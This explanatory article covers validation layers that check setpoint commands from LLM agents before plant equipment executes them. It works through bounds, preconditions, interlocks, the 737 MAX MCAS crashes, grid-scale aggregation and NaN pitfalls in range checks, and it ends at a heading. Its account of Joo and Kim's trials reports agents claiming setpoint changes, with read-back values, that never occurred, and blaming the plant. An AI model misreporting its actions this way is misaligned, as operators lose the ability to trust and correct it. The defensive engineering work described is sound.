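# Checking bounded, low-risk actuator commands before execution, and testing the checks with faulty sensors and inputs

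## What a validation layer does and where it sits

A validation layer is software that sits between physical equipment and whatever proposes changes to it. It decides whether each proposed command may be executed. The commands are small, such as moving a temperature target by half a degree or starting a spare pump. Operators and fixed programs used to issue nearly all of them, but since about 2025, engineers have also been connecting agents built on large language models (LLMs) to such equipment. An LLM can produce sensible and absurd commands in the same tidy format, so something other than the LLM has to tell them apart.

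### The parts and their order of authority

The *proposer* is whatever suggests a command: an LLM agent, a learned control policy, a scheduler or a person. Its suggestion goes to the validation layer, which consists of one or more *checks*, each a single test such as a range test. The layer sits above a conventional controller, usually a simple feedback loop. The controller reads a sensor and keeps adjusting an *actuator* (a valve, a damper, a heater) to keep a measured quantity near a target value, the *setpoint*. An *actuator command* is any instruction that drives the actuator directly or changes the setpoint. *Interlocks* are independent protective logic that overrides commands when the plant reaches a limit.

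In most recent designs for buildings and process plants, the agent changes setpoints and the control loop moves the valves. Speed is a large part of the reason. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe the LLM as a slow supervisor that picks new values every few seconds or minutes, above an inner loop that works in milliseconds. The last value stays in force between calls to the model and when a call fails. Loops in buildings are slower, but the work is divided the same way.

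Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, write out who overrides whom. Their simulated chemical plant has eight control loops, 11 interlocks and an LLM agent whose job is to recover from equipment faults. A command reaches the plant in three steps:

```
u_sup = A_sup(u_BPCS, a)
u_SIS = A_SIS(u_sup, q)
u_act = F(u_SIS, f)
```

Here `u_BPCS` is what the conventional controllers request (BPCS stands for basic process control system), and `a` is the agent's request after the validation layer has accepted it. The second line applies the overrides of the active interlocks, `q`. The industry calls this protective equipment a safety instrumented system (SIS). The last line applies the faults in the equipment itself, `f`. Each line can undo the one above it, so an accepted command has the lowest priority in the chain. In one scenario, the hydrogen vent valve loses capacity until it can open only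 20% of the way. If an interlock then commands it to open fully, it still opens only 20%.

A validation layer depends on commands having no other route to the actuator. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change setpoints on a real low-humidity air-handling plant in South Korea through a single write path, and put the whole layer on that path. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent at a synchrotron, an accelerator that serves as an X-ray source. Five checks run inside the server that issues the motor commands, so the model cannot bypass them.

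### An invented example: the air handler

An air handler conditions the air for part of a building. Fans blow air across a cooling coil and on into the rooms. In this invented case one air handler serves a single large room, and a conventional controller holds the supply air at its setpoint by opening and closing the chilled-water valve on the coil. Warmer supply air saves cooling energy but lets the room heat up. An LLM agent reads the plant data and proposes new supply-air setpoints, under these rules:

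- The setpoint must stay between 16.0 and 24.0 °C.
- One command may move it by at most 0.5 °C, and an hour's commands by at most 2.0 °C.
- At least 10 minutes must pass between commands.
- The agent may raise the setpoint only if the room reads at most 27.0 °C and the reading is at most 60 seconds old.

The limits on range, step, hourly change and spacing are *bounds*. The rule about the room is a *precondition*, a statement about the plant that must be true before the command may pass. This precondition applies only to commands that raise the setpoint, because lowering the setpoint cools the room.

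Rules of this kind are ordinary. The layer that Joo and Kim built first checks whether the agent has permission to change the setpoint, then whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently changed something on the plant. It then applies limits on step size, hourly change and cumulative change, and a waiting time. The layer writes the value only after these checks, then reads it back and logs the command. In one of their tasks, the agent could move a supply-air setpoint between 15 and 21 °C, which is close to the invented case.

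### From a command and a reading to a verdict

In mathematical terms the layer is a function. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write it as

```
z = V(x, a, K, M)
```

where `a` is the proposed action, `x` the state of the plant, `K` stored knowledge about the plant (which pumps exist, for instance) and `M` a model of how the plant behaves, which some layers use to simulate the action first. The output `z` is the verdict.

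The symbol `x` stands for the state of the plant, but a validation layer has only a sensor reading taken some time earlier. If that reading is wrong, the layer can give the wrong verdict even when its rules are flawless.

The validation layer can return one of four verdicts. *Accept* sends the command on unchanged. *Refuse* drops the command and keeps the old setpoint. *Alter* replaces the command with a permitted one, so an agent that requests a rise of 0.8 °C might get 0.5 °C. *Hold* delays the command and leaves the setpoint unchanged until a missing requirement is met, such as a fresh reading or a person's approval.

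The simplest way to alter a command is to clamp it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula max(−1, min(1, u)) for an input `u` with limits of −1 and 1. The same formula with limits of 16 and 24 would keep the air handler's setpoint in range.

Many layers return fewer verdicts. The "command gate" in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) returns only allow or deny. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that LLMs recommend in industrial plants, leaves some of the caution to the proposer by counting "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid proposals when the evidence is poor. Such caution is desirable in an agent, but a validation layer that relied on it would depend on the component it is meant to check.

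An acceptance means little by itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* includes a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can make a denied action happen if the gate is correct and deterministic, contains no LLM, and sits on every path. The theorem guarantees authorization, but not that the permitted actions are good ones. Misra and colleagues similarly write that a pass establishes that one proposed action satisfied one version of one plant's written rules, not that the plant is safe.

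Some validation layers contain an LLM. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), the validator was an LLM agent with a tool that checked whether heater outputs were between 0 and 30. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five configurations, one of which uses a second call to the same model as a judge. They warn that the two calls may make correlated errors.

### Interlocks, safety filters and monitors

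HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates three jobs: control within normal limits, automatic termination of a hazard that has begun, and prevention of control actions that might start one. The validation layer handles prevention, while termination is mostly left to interlocks. The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an interlock as "a protective response which is initiated by an out-of-limit process condition", so an interlock can act whether or not anybody issued a command. The University of Kentucky's *Sequence of Operation* for an air handler includes a typical interlock, a hard-wired thermostat at the inlet of the chilled-water coil that stops the supply fan and closes all the dampers when the temperature is below 40 °F (about 4 °C).

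The boundary between interlocks and preconditions is not always clear, because the same glossary entry also covers devices that prevent one part of a process from running unless another part is running. ACHR News' *Software vs Hardwired Interlocks Part I* describes an air handler whose outdoor-air damper may open only once the supply fan is proven to be on, which looks much like a precondition. An interlock differs in its independence, with separate sensing, separate logic and authority over every source of commands. An interlock that exists only as code in the controller that also runs the validation layer has little independence, since one crash could disable both.

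A fault from *OperAItor* shows why independence matters. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. If its pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, a controller that holds the *reading* at 3.0 bar pushes the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. At 4.0 bar, an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents. The interlock still trips because the simulation gives it the true pressure, whereas real interlocks rely on their own sensors, which can also fail.

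A *safety filter* comes from control theory and works on the control signal continuously. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three components: a monitor that checks each proposed control action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when the monitor flags it. Some filters switch to the fallback at the edge of the safe region. Others solve a small optimization problem at every cycle to find and apply the control action that meets the safety condition and is closest to the requested one.

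A system is "safe" here only if it can still avoid failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but is already outside the safe set because braking cannot stop it in time. A filter that keeps a system inside such a set comes with a proof, which holds if the system starts inside the set, the fallback works and the model of the dynamics is right.

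The air handler's layer has no proof of this kind. It checks one command against written rules, then does nothing until the next command, at least ten minutes later. If the room overheats in between, the controller, the interlocks and the people in the building have to deal with it. Even if one stretched Wang and colleagues' definition to cover the layer, with "keep the old setpoint" as the fallback policy, the proof would not apply, because it depends on the fallback being safe and nobody has shown that the old setpoint always is.

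A *monitor* in the everyday sense only watches and warns, though inside a safety filter the word means the part that assesses safety. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an alarm cannot prevent unsafe execution unless some component has the authority to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the pilot could not hear them. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

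### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between a fault, an error and a failure. Suppose the room sensor sticks at 26.2 °C. This defect is the *fault*, and it has no effect while the room really is at 26.2 °C. By mid-afternoon the room has reached 27.8 °C, but the layer still has 26.2 °C in memory. This wrong value inside the system is the *error*. The agent now proposes to raise the setpoint from 18.0 to 18.5 °C. Every bound is satisfied because the frozen value is below 27.0 °C, and the value passes the age test because it arrives with a fresh timestamp every few seconds. The layer therefore accepts a command that it should have refused, which is the *failure*.

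This kind of failure is a *false acceptance*. If the sensor had stuck at 27.5 °C in a room at 25 °C, the layer would have rejected a harmless increase in the setpoint, which is a *false rejection*. If the agent had proposed lowering the setpoint that afternoon, the same fault and error would have caused no failure, because the rule about room temperature does not apply to lowering the setpoint. Telling these cases apart requires the real room temperature, the *ground truth*. The layer does not have it, so whoever tests the layer must get it from a source other than the sensor under test.

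### Why LLM agents made the subject current

Control engineers have put checks around untrusted controllers for decades. In 2025 and 2026, LLMs began proposing the commands to be checked. An LLM can read alarms, manuals and trends and suggest a reasonable response to a situation nobody programmed for. Vyas and colleagues note that it can also invent component names, propose infeasible actions and ignore actuator limits.

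Designs with a separate check have spread quickly. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a model proposes heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a simulated building every 15 minutes, and a rule-based program takes over whenever the model's answer is invalid. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) stacks command checks, communication monitoring and device-level limits for robots. In the robotics forum post *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a developer named Julio reports running one such layer on a wheeled robot, a television and a robot vacuum.

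People disagree about how much authority the agent should have. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning work, recommends that the LLM only advise in closed-loop control. Misra and colleagues distinguish between giving advice, making proposals that need a person's approval, and acting autonomously within fixed limits. The air handler's agent has the third level of authority, which is the widest.

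Joo and Kim gave their agents similar freedom on real equipment. Over 14 live runs, 61 commands reached the layer, which refused 25. Of those, 15 named a setpoint not permitted in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The researchers deliberately withheld the limits and the agents had to learn them from the refusals, so the share of commands refused is not an error rate.

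More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported setpoint changes that never happened. One agent issued no commands for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes in that time, four of them with read-back values. The agents also brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, which is why people will keep connecting them.

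## What makes an action bounded and low-risk

When an agent may act without asking anybody, it is usually because its actions are supposed to be bounded and low-risk. The two words describe different things, though people tend to use them as a pair.

A command is *bounded* if it stays within fixed limits on value, step size, rate of change or cumulative change across commands. To check this, a validation layer needs the command, the current setpoint and a record of earlier commands, but no information about the room.

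An action is *low-risk* if its worst credible result, in the states where the layer permits it, is minor and can be undone. Whether an action qualifies depends on the plant as well as the command.

Neither boundedness nor low risk implies the other. Suppose the air handler's room holds computer servers whose workload has just doubled, and the room is at 26.8 °C and warming by a degree every five minutes. Raising the supply-air setpoint from 18.0 to 18.5 °C satisfies every bound, as well as the precondition that the room be below 27.0 °C, but it reduces cooling in a room that is about to overheat. If the room were instead empty for a long weekend and held nothing that heat could spoil, moving the setpoint from 16.0 to 22.0 °C in one command would do no harm, even though the change is twelve times the permitted step.

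### Severity, reversibility and scope

To decide which actions are low-risk, engineers mostly look at how bad the worst result would be (severity), whether anyone can undo it (reversibility) and how much it would affect (scope). A worked-out example comes from mobile phone networks, where LLM agents propose changes such as switching off part of the network at night to save energy. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, put a validation layer between such agents and the network. They give it a catalogue of ten action types, each with a reversibility class and a risk class that they fix in advance. Five of the ten are:

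| Action | Reversibility | Risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce radio power | reversible | low |
| Put a cell to sleep | reversible | medium |
| Redirect load | reversible | medium |
| Reconfigure the radio | reversible at a cost | high |
| Escalate a service-level problem | irreversible | low |

The last row is a good reason to keep two columns. Nobody can take back an escalation, but it presumably does little more than alert someone.

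"Reversible" is the hardest of these labels to apply correctly. In this design, every action outside the irreversible class must carry a rollback handle, a reference to a procedure for undoing it. The layer rejects the command if the handle is missing, expired or already used. Zhenyu Liu and colleagues point out that a valid handle does not establish that the network can physically recover. The air handler has the same limitation. The agent can return the setpoint to 18.0 °C in a second, but the room may need an hour to cool, and any medicine that spoils in the meantime cannot be restored.

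In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat reversibility as a property of the application. They class an agent's code commit as reversible and its control commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. That looks too broad for a half-degree change in supply air temperature, but they are right to judge reversibility by the process rather than the command.

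The catalogue has no column for scope. Each command instead lists the cells and resources it would affect, and the layer takes their condition into account when it computes a risk score:

```
r = 0.3 φ + 0.3 σ + 0.2 c + 0.2 n
```

Here `φ` is the risk class as a number (0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for high). The other terms run from 0 to 1: `σ` is the age of the agent's information relative to the maximum allowed, `c` is the degree of conflict with other pending commands, and `n` is how heavily the network is using the affected resources. For energy-saving actions, a command that scores 0.30 or less may go ahead at once if it passes the other checks. The layer refuses one that scores 0.80 or more, and normally looks for more evidence if the score is in between.

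Reconfiguring the radio is a high-risk action, but with fresh information and an idle network the formula scores it 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which meets the threshold. Reducing radio power is low-risk, but with information at the 30-second age limit it scores 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36 and misses the threshold. The situation can change the score by 0.70, compared with at most 0.18 for the action's risk class. This ratio is a design choice rather than a finding, because the researchers set the default weights by hand. Still, this weighting fits the definition of low-risk better than the catalogue does, because the catalogue has to give each action one label for all situations.

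### Rating the action or rating the system

Other frameworks rate whole agent systems rather than individual actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and "blast radius", the paper's term for scope. A 3 on any dimension puts the system in the top tier, high risk, whatever its average. The paper's illustrative profile for physical agents, such as autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation, averages only 1.92 but falls in the top tier because it scores 3 on autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility.

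The air handler's agent would probably fall in the top tier too. It adjusts the air, reads the result and adjusts again, and a continuous autonomous feedback loop scores 3 for "temporal coupling". Cutting the permitted step from 0.5 °C to 0.1 °C would not change that score. Controls for the top tier include third-party validation, regulatory reporting and perhaps board approval, which is heavy oversight for a system that does a thermostat's job. Hannah Liu and colleagues expect the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

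Actions can be rated individually because a validation layer checks one command at a time, and the label "high-risk system" does not distinguish a half-degree change from a command to stop the fans. A reason to rate the whole system is that some risks depend on how often the agent acts, how many copies of it are running and whether anybody is watching, which a catalogue of individual actions does not record.

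Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, take a position between the two. Their unit is the deployment: one version of a model, with particular tools and credentials, in a particular environment. They describe its scope as

```
S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)
```

where `T` is the level of autonomy, `O` the conditions under which the agent operates, `A+` and `A−` the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and `C` the controls around it. Any claim that the agent is reliable holds only inside that scope. For the air handler, the claim would cover this agent, in this room, changing this setpoint and never the fans, behind this validation layer. A new model version or a new use for the room could void it.

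This seems the most workable of the three. It gives the layer a list of permitted actions to enforce and ties that list to the circumstances that made those actions acceptable. How much testing the agent needs before anyone connects it can then depend on the system's rating.

### The argument from harmless actions

People who give an agent a short list of small actions are relying on an argument that they seldom write out:

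1. The agent can affect the plant only through the actions on the list.
2. Each action on the list is harmless whenever the layer permits it.
3. Harmless actions remain harmless in combination, whether one agent repeats them or many agents take them at once.
4. Therefore the agent is harmless.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Engineers can make the first premise true by giving the agent a single write path that passes through the layer. The second depends on the state of the plant. The third is the weakest and usually goes unstated.

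A rule that every result must be minor limits the size of each change but not the total change. If each permitted step warms the room by 0.3 °C, which nobody would notice, ten steps will warm it by 3 °C.

A stricter rule repairs the argument for a single agent. Engineers choose a set `S` of acceptable plant states in advance, and the layer permits an action only if the plant will still be in `S` afterwards:

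```
if x_k is in S and the layer permits a_k, then x_(k+1) is in S
```

Here `x_k` is the state before the k-th action, `a_k`. If the plant starts in `S`, it is still there after one action, and therefore after any number. Safety filters use the same reasoning. It works only if somebody can define `S` and predict the next state, and if nothing else pushes the plant out of `S` in the meantime.

Even without the repair, the argument has some value, because small steps limit the damage from any single mistake and give people time to notice repeated mistakes.

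### Safe in one state and not in another

The command to put a cell to sleep is the same every time, and it has no size to limit because the cell is either asleep or awake. At three in the morning, the neighbouring cells can take over its few users, but on the evening of a concert they may have no room, and people lose their connections. Zhenyu Liu and colleagues use this action as their opening example because the agent's command does not include how much capacity the neighbours have, so the layer has to get that information elsewhere. The "medium" label in their catalogue does not describe either case well because it is a compromise between them.

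So the second premise is false if it means the action is harmless in every state. It can be true of the states in which the layer permits the action, provided the preconditions cover every condition that determines whether it is harmful. In the server room example above they do not, because the rule checks the room's temperature but not how fast it is rising. An engineer who notices this can add a rule about the rate, which makes this the easiest of the hard cases to fix, but preconditions cover only the dangers somebody has thought of.

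### Small steps that add up

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that limited the size of individual commands but did not adequately limit their total. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high. An early version could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, according to the news site ThePrint. Boeing later extended the function to lower speeds, and KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the new limit as 2.5 degrees per command.

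Boeing rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, "major" meant that the event was unlikely and might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it. According to KNKT, Boeing expected them to respond correctly within three seconds and judged that they could counter each input with the control column alone. Boeing reassessed the hazard after revising the function in 2016 and kept the same rating.

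A rating more severe than "major" would have required Boeing to trace systematically what happens when each part fails. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have exposed the function's dependence on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing could have used a second sensor, but the "major" rating did not require one.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots used the switches on their control wheels to bring the stabilizer back, and about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to a review of the aircraft by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, releasing the switches reset MCAS, and each new command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. If a crew reverses only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, four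 activations leave the stabilizer 2 degrees out of place.

The crew of flight 610 later faced more than 20 activations in six minutes. They fully countered all but the last few, which they countered only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The NTSB describes only three automatic inputs on that flight, so a crash did not require a long series of them.

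Each activation looked acceptable by the usual criteria because it had a limit and the pilots could reverse it, but reversing one activation set up the next. Boeing's assessment covered single inputs, not the series that the crews had to deal with. The official accounts differ on how far the tests went. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried the function in a simulator up to its maximum authority, whereas KNKT found that no test had let the stabilizer reach the 2.5-degree limit. Either way, the tests did not simulate a false sensor reading with all the alarms it set off.

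The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, blamed the way Boeing had divided up the assessment. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents, and recommended assessing such functions at the level of the whole aircraft. This strongly supports rating whole systems rather than single activations, because even a careful assessment of one activation would not have covered the reset.

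The repairs, though, were mostly new rules for individual commands. Besides making MCAS compare both sensors, Boeing limited it to one activation per high-angle event and made it stop moving the stabilizer before the pilots lose the control they need to fly the aircraft. That last rule limits not only how far one command can move the aircraft but also where the aircraft can end up, as the set `S` does.

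The air handler's rules are better than those of the original MCAS in one respect, because the setpoint can never leave the range of 16.0 to 24.0 °C. However, permitted steps can move it from one end of that range to the other in four hours, and supply air at 24.0 °C may be acceptable for the room on some days but not on others.

### Many devices doing the same small thing

Switching on one air conditioner carries very little risk, but switching on many at once can disturb a power grid. Loeb (2018), in *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated*, reports that internet-connected heaters and air conditioners use 1,500 to 5,000 watts each. At 3,000 watts each, 100,000 of them draw 300 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A grid must balance generation and consumption from moment to moment, so a sudden jump of that size can disturb its frequency.

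Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker who takes control of many such appliances and switches them together. The simulated attacks caused local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts, but the analysis left out much of the equipment that protects grids against sudden imbalances. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, included this equipment when they modelled how failures spread through a large North American grid, and found that it limits the effect considerably. One such protection automatically disconnects some customers when the frequency falls, so that the rest keep their power.

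*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) challenges the conclusion that existing protections prevent large-scale harm, arguing that an attacker who knows the state of the grid can mount more sophisticated attacks. The disagreement is about how far the damage spreads, and the third premise fails on either view. The protections act as an interlock, but even when they work, some people may lose power after a large number of individually harmless switching actions.

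All three studies are about deliberate attacks, and none tested LLM agents. Agents could act simultaneously without an attacker, for instance if many buildings ran the same model and it reacted to the same price signal in the same minute. A few hundred air handlers would probably be too few to disrupt a national grid, but they could overload something smaller. For example, 40 air handlers might share one chilled-water plant, each with its own agent and validation layer. The rules allow every agent to lower its setpoint by 0.5 °C, even in a warm room. If all 40 do so on a hot afternoon, their valves open further, the plant can run out of cooling capacity, and some rooms get warmer.

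Each of the 40 layers has applied its rules correctly, but none has information about the other 39 commands. Hsu and colleagues describe a related problem with agents that a bank builds on a common platform. A fault in a shared component affects all the agents at once but does not appear in any of their individual profiles. They propose a separate profile for the platform, with a ceiling on what any agent built on it can do. A ceiling on each agent would not be enough for the chilled-water plant, which needs a limit on the total drawn by all 40 air handlers. Whatever enforces that limit needs data on what all of them are drawing.

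## Checks on the command itself

Checks on the command itself use no information about the room, so they give the same verdict whether it is cold or overheating. On the other hand, a faulty room sensor cannot mislead them. For the air handler they fit into a few lines of Python:

```
def check(cmd, now):
    if cmd.target != "supply_air_setpoint":        return "unknown target"
    if type(cmd.value) not in (int, float):        return "wrong type"
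    if cmd.unit != "degC":                         return "wrong unit"
    if not isfinite(cmd.value):                    return "not finite"
    if not 16.0 <= cmd.value <= 24.0:              return "out of range"
    step = abs(cmd.value - current_setpoint())
    if not step <= 0.5:                            return "step too large"
    if not moved_in_last_hour(now) + step <= 2.0:  return "hourly limit"
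    if not now - last_change >= 600:               return "too soon"
    return "accept"
```

The last two rules rely on the layer's own record of past changes, which a restart can erase. The type test has to come before the arithmetic, because a program cannot subtract a number from a word. A command that breaks two rules is logged only under whichever comes first, so the order of the rules also affects any count of refusals by cause.

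### Target, type and unit

The first line accepts one named target and rejects everything else. A list of forbidden targets would be weaker because it would allow any name nobody had thought to forbid, including names an LLM made up.

Checking the target includes checking that the command is addressed to the component that receives it. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a debugging command that interrupts the running program. The command includes the address of the component it is meant for, but ArduPilot ignores the address, so a command meant for another device on board can interrupt the flight controller. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this flaw using LLM agents that read the code of ArduPilot and a similar program, PX4, and tested suspected flaws in a simulator. The agents proposed 428 flaws, of which the researchers confirmed 105 after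 simulation and manual review. Of those, 57 were errors in handling command inputs.

Python treats the logical value True as the integer 1, so True passes a check for integers. Sultan, Sultan and colleagues (2026), a student team designing a vehicle for a NASA competition, encountered this problem when writing the software for its laser rangefinder, as described in *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover*. Their code explicitly rejects Boolean values as distances. Without that test, the rover would record True as a distance of 1 cm, because it also passes the checks that a distance is finite and greater than zero. The team tested this rejection as one of 30 checks on simulated hardware and has not yet reported trials with a physical rover.

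Commands have the same weakness as distance readings, because True is treated as 1. The air handler would reject True as a setpoint, since 1 °C is out of range. But a damper that accepts any position from 0 (closed) to 1 (open) would accept True and open fully.

A range check also catches some unit mistakes. The air handler's range of 16 to 24 °C is about 61 to 75 °F, so a setpoint in Fahrenheit always falls outside it. However, a change given in Fahrenheit would pass, because "raise by 0.5" is a permitted step in either unit. Controllers may also store 18.5 °C as the integer 185, which requires another conversion. Joo and Kim's description of the Korean plant records the unit, raw scale and controller address for 33 of the 42 points. The plant description seems the right place for this information, because a conversion defined once is easier to get right than one that every agent repeats.

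The layer should check the exact value it will write, after every conversion. Liang and colleagues found handlers that convert or truncate a number before validating it. A layer that did this would truncate 24.9 to 24, accept 24, and then write either 24.9, which it hadn't checked, or 24, which nobody had requested. Conversion can also make a negative number positive. ArduPilot's command for repeating a servo movement accepts negative counts. If the program stores such a count in an unsigned field, it becomes a very large positive number (−1 becomes 65,535 in a 16-bit field), and the servo moves back and forth more or less indefinitely.

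### The value that passes a range check by failing every comparison

Computer arithmetic has a special value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. An LLM can also simply write it, because Python's standard reader for JSON, the text format in which most agents send their commands, accepts the bare word NaN. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than something comes out false. That makes these two range checks different:

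```
if x > 24.0 or x < 16.0: refuse      # otherwise accept
if 16.0 <= x <= 24.0:    accept      # otherwise refuse
```

The two versions agree on every ordinary number but differ on NaN. The first accepts NaN because it is neither above 24 nor below 16, while the second rejects it because it is not between 16 and 24 either. The code for the air handler tests separately for finite numbers and also writes every limit in the second form, so that a single mistake does not let NaN through.

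If NaN does get in, it can disable other checks. Suppose the layer has stored it as the current setpoint. The difference between NaN and any new setpoint is NaN, so the rule "refuse if the step is above 0.5" will let the next command through, however large the step. That command replaces the stored NaN with an ordinary number, and the step rule works again. The hourly total takes longer to recover, because it now includes a step of NaN, and NaN plus any number is NaN. The rule "refuse if the total is above 2.0" therefore refuses nothing for as long as that step counts towards the total. If the rules were written the other way round, as in "accept only if the step is at most 0.5", the stored NaN would make the layer refuse every command until somebody reset it, which is a nuisance but one that people notice.

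Clamping does not catch NaN either. In Python, max(16, min(24, x)) returns 24 when x is NaN, so a meaningless request becomes a request for the highest permitted temperature. With the arguments in a different order, the result can be 16 or NaN.

Drone software has the same flaw. Liang and colleagues found command handlers that accepted NaN or a negative number as the radius of a circular "geofence", a boundary that the drone must stay inside or outside. They report that such values can make a fence the drone must stay inside impossible to satisfy, and can weaken one it must stay outside. For example, if the program tests whether the distance to the centre is less than the radius, it never detects an intrusion into a forbidden circle whose radius is NaN.

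### How far permitted steps can go

Suppose the air handler's setpoint is 16.0 °C, and the agent requests the largest permitted rise as often as it can. Commands at 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes raise the setpoint to 18.0 °C. The next command, at 40 minutes, meets the step limit and the waiting time, but the layer refuses it because it would bring the hour's total rise to 2.5 °C, which exceeds the hourly limit. Without the hourly limit, the other two checks would allow six commands an hour, or a rise of 3.0 °C.

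At 60 minutes, the first command no longer counts toward the hourly limit, and the agent can continue. Going from 16 to 24 °C takes 16 steps in four groups of four, with the last step 3 hours and 30 minutes after the first. Without the hourly limit, the same change would take 2 hours and 30 minutes.

These figures assume that "an hour" means the 60 minutes before each command. Some programmers would instead reset a counter at the start of each clock hour. The agent could then send four commands between 10:20 and 10:50 and two more at 11:00 and 11:10, which adds up to 3.0 °C in 50 minutes and exceeds the hourly limit.

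The code above counts the sizes of both upward and downward moves toward the hourly limit. An agent that has raised the setpoint by 2.0 °C in half an hour, and then finds the room overheating, must therefore wait until the hour is up before it can undo one step. Counting only the net change would avoid this, but would let the agent move the setpoint up and down by 0.5 °C all day, wearing the valve for no benefit. Exempting downward moves from the hourly limit would also avoid the delay, and lowering the setpoint usually makes this room safer. However, 40 air handlers on one chilled-water plant might then all increase their cooling demand at once.

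An hourly limit slows a long series of small steps but does not stop it. A *cumulative* limit stops the series by restricting how far the agent can move the setpoint from a baseline, however long it takes. If the air handler had a baseline of 16.0 °C and a cumulative limit of 3.0 °C, the setpoint would reach 19.0 °C after 70 minutes, and the agent could not raise it further until a person reset the baseline.

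### The limits in use on a real plant

Joo and Kim built their layer for a Korean plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as factories do for industrial dry rooms. Its checks run in much the same order as the air handler's, and it has both an hourly and a cumulative limit.

In one task, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success. It could move the supply-air setpoint between 15 and 21 °C. Each degree of supply air warms this chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so the full range would have allowed a rise of about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit of 3 °C on setpoint changes allowed only about 0.5 °C. The agent could still succeed, but it could not quite reach the 0.6 °C target. The chamber also responds with a time constant of about three hours, so an agent that doesn't wait between changes can reach the limit before most of the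 warming appears. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

Anyone setting several limits should do this arithmetic first, because it shows which limit will actually restrict the agent and whether the task is still possible.

Of the 15 commands that the layer refused for naming the wrong setpoint, 11 were for the chilled water, three for the drying rotor and one for a fan. The chilled-water requests were understandable, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. Two other commands never reached the layer, because they named a setpoint that the plant does not let software change.

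The other ten refusals all came from the cumulative and step limits, and the range check refused nothing. A layer that tested only names and ranges would have let all ten commands through. These results come from one plant with two tasks and might differ elsewhere. The runs also did not test the rule about recent changes by people, because nobody changed anything during them.

Reading the setpoint back after each write shows whether the controller has rounded, clipped or lost part of a command. For example, a drone's flight plan can include a command to force the motors off. Liang and colleagues found that the PX4 autopilot accepts this command but drops the "force" part, so it later treats the command as an ordinary request to switch off, which it may reject. Comparing the stored command with the original would have revealed the loss.

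The read-back and the log also provide a record of events that does not depend on the agent. The agent that reported five setpoint changes it had not made checked the real setpoint twice, saw that it had not moved, and attributed this to the plant. The air handler's layer should therefore calculate each step from the setpoint in the controller rather than from the agent's assumed value.

### A lighter set of checks

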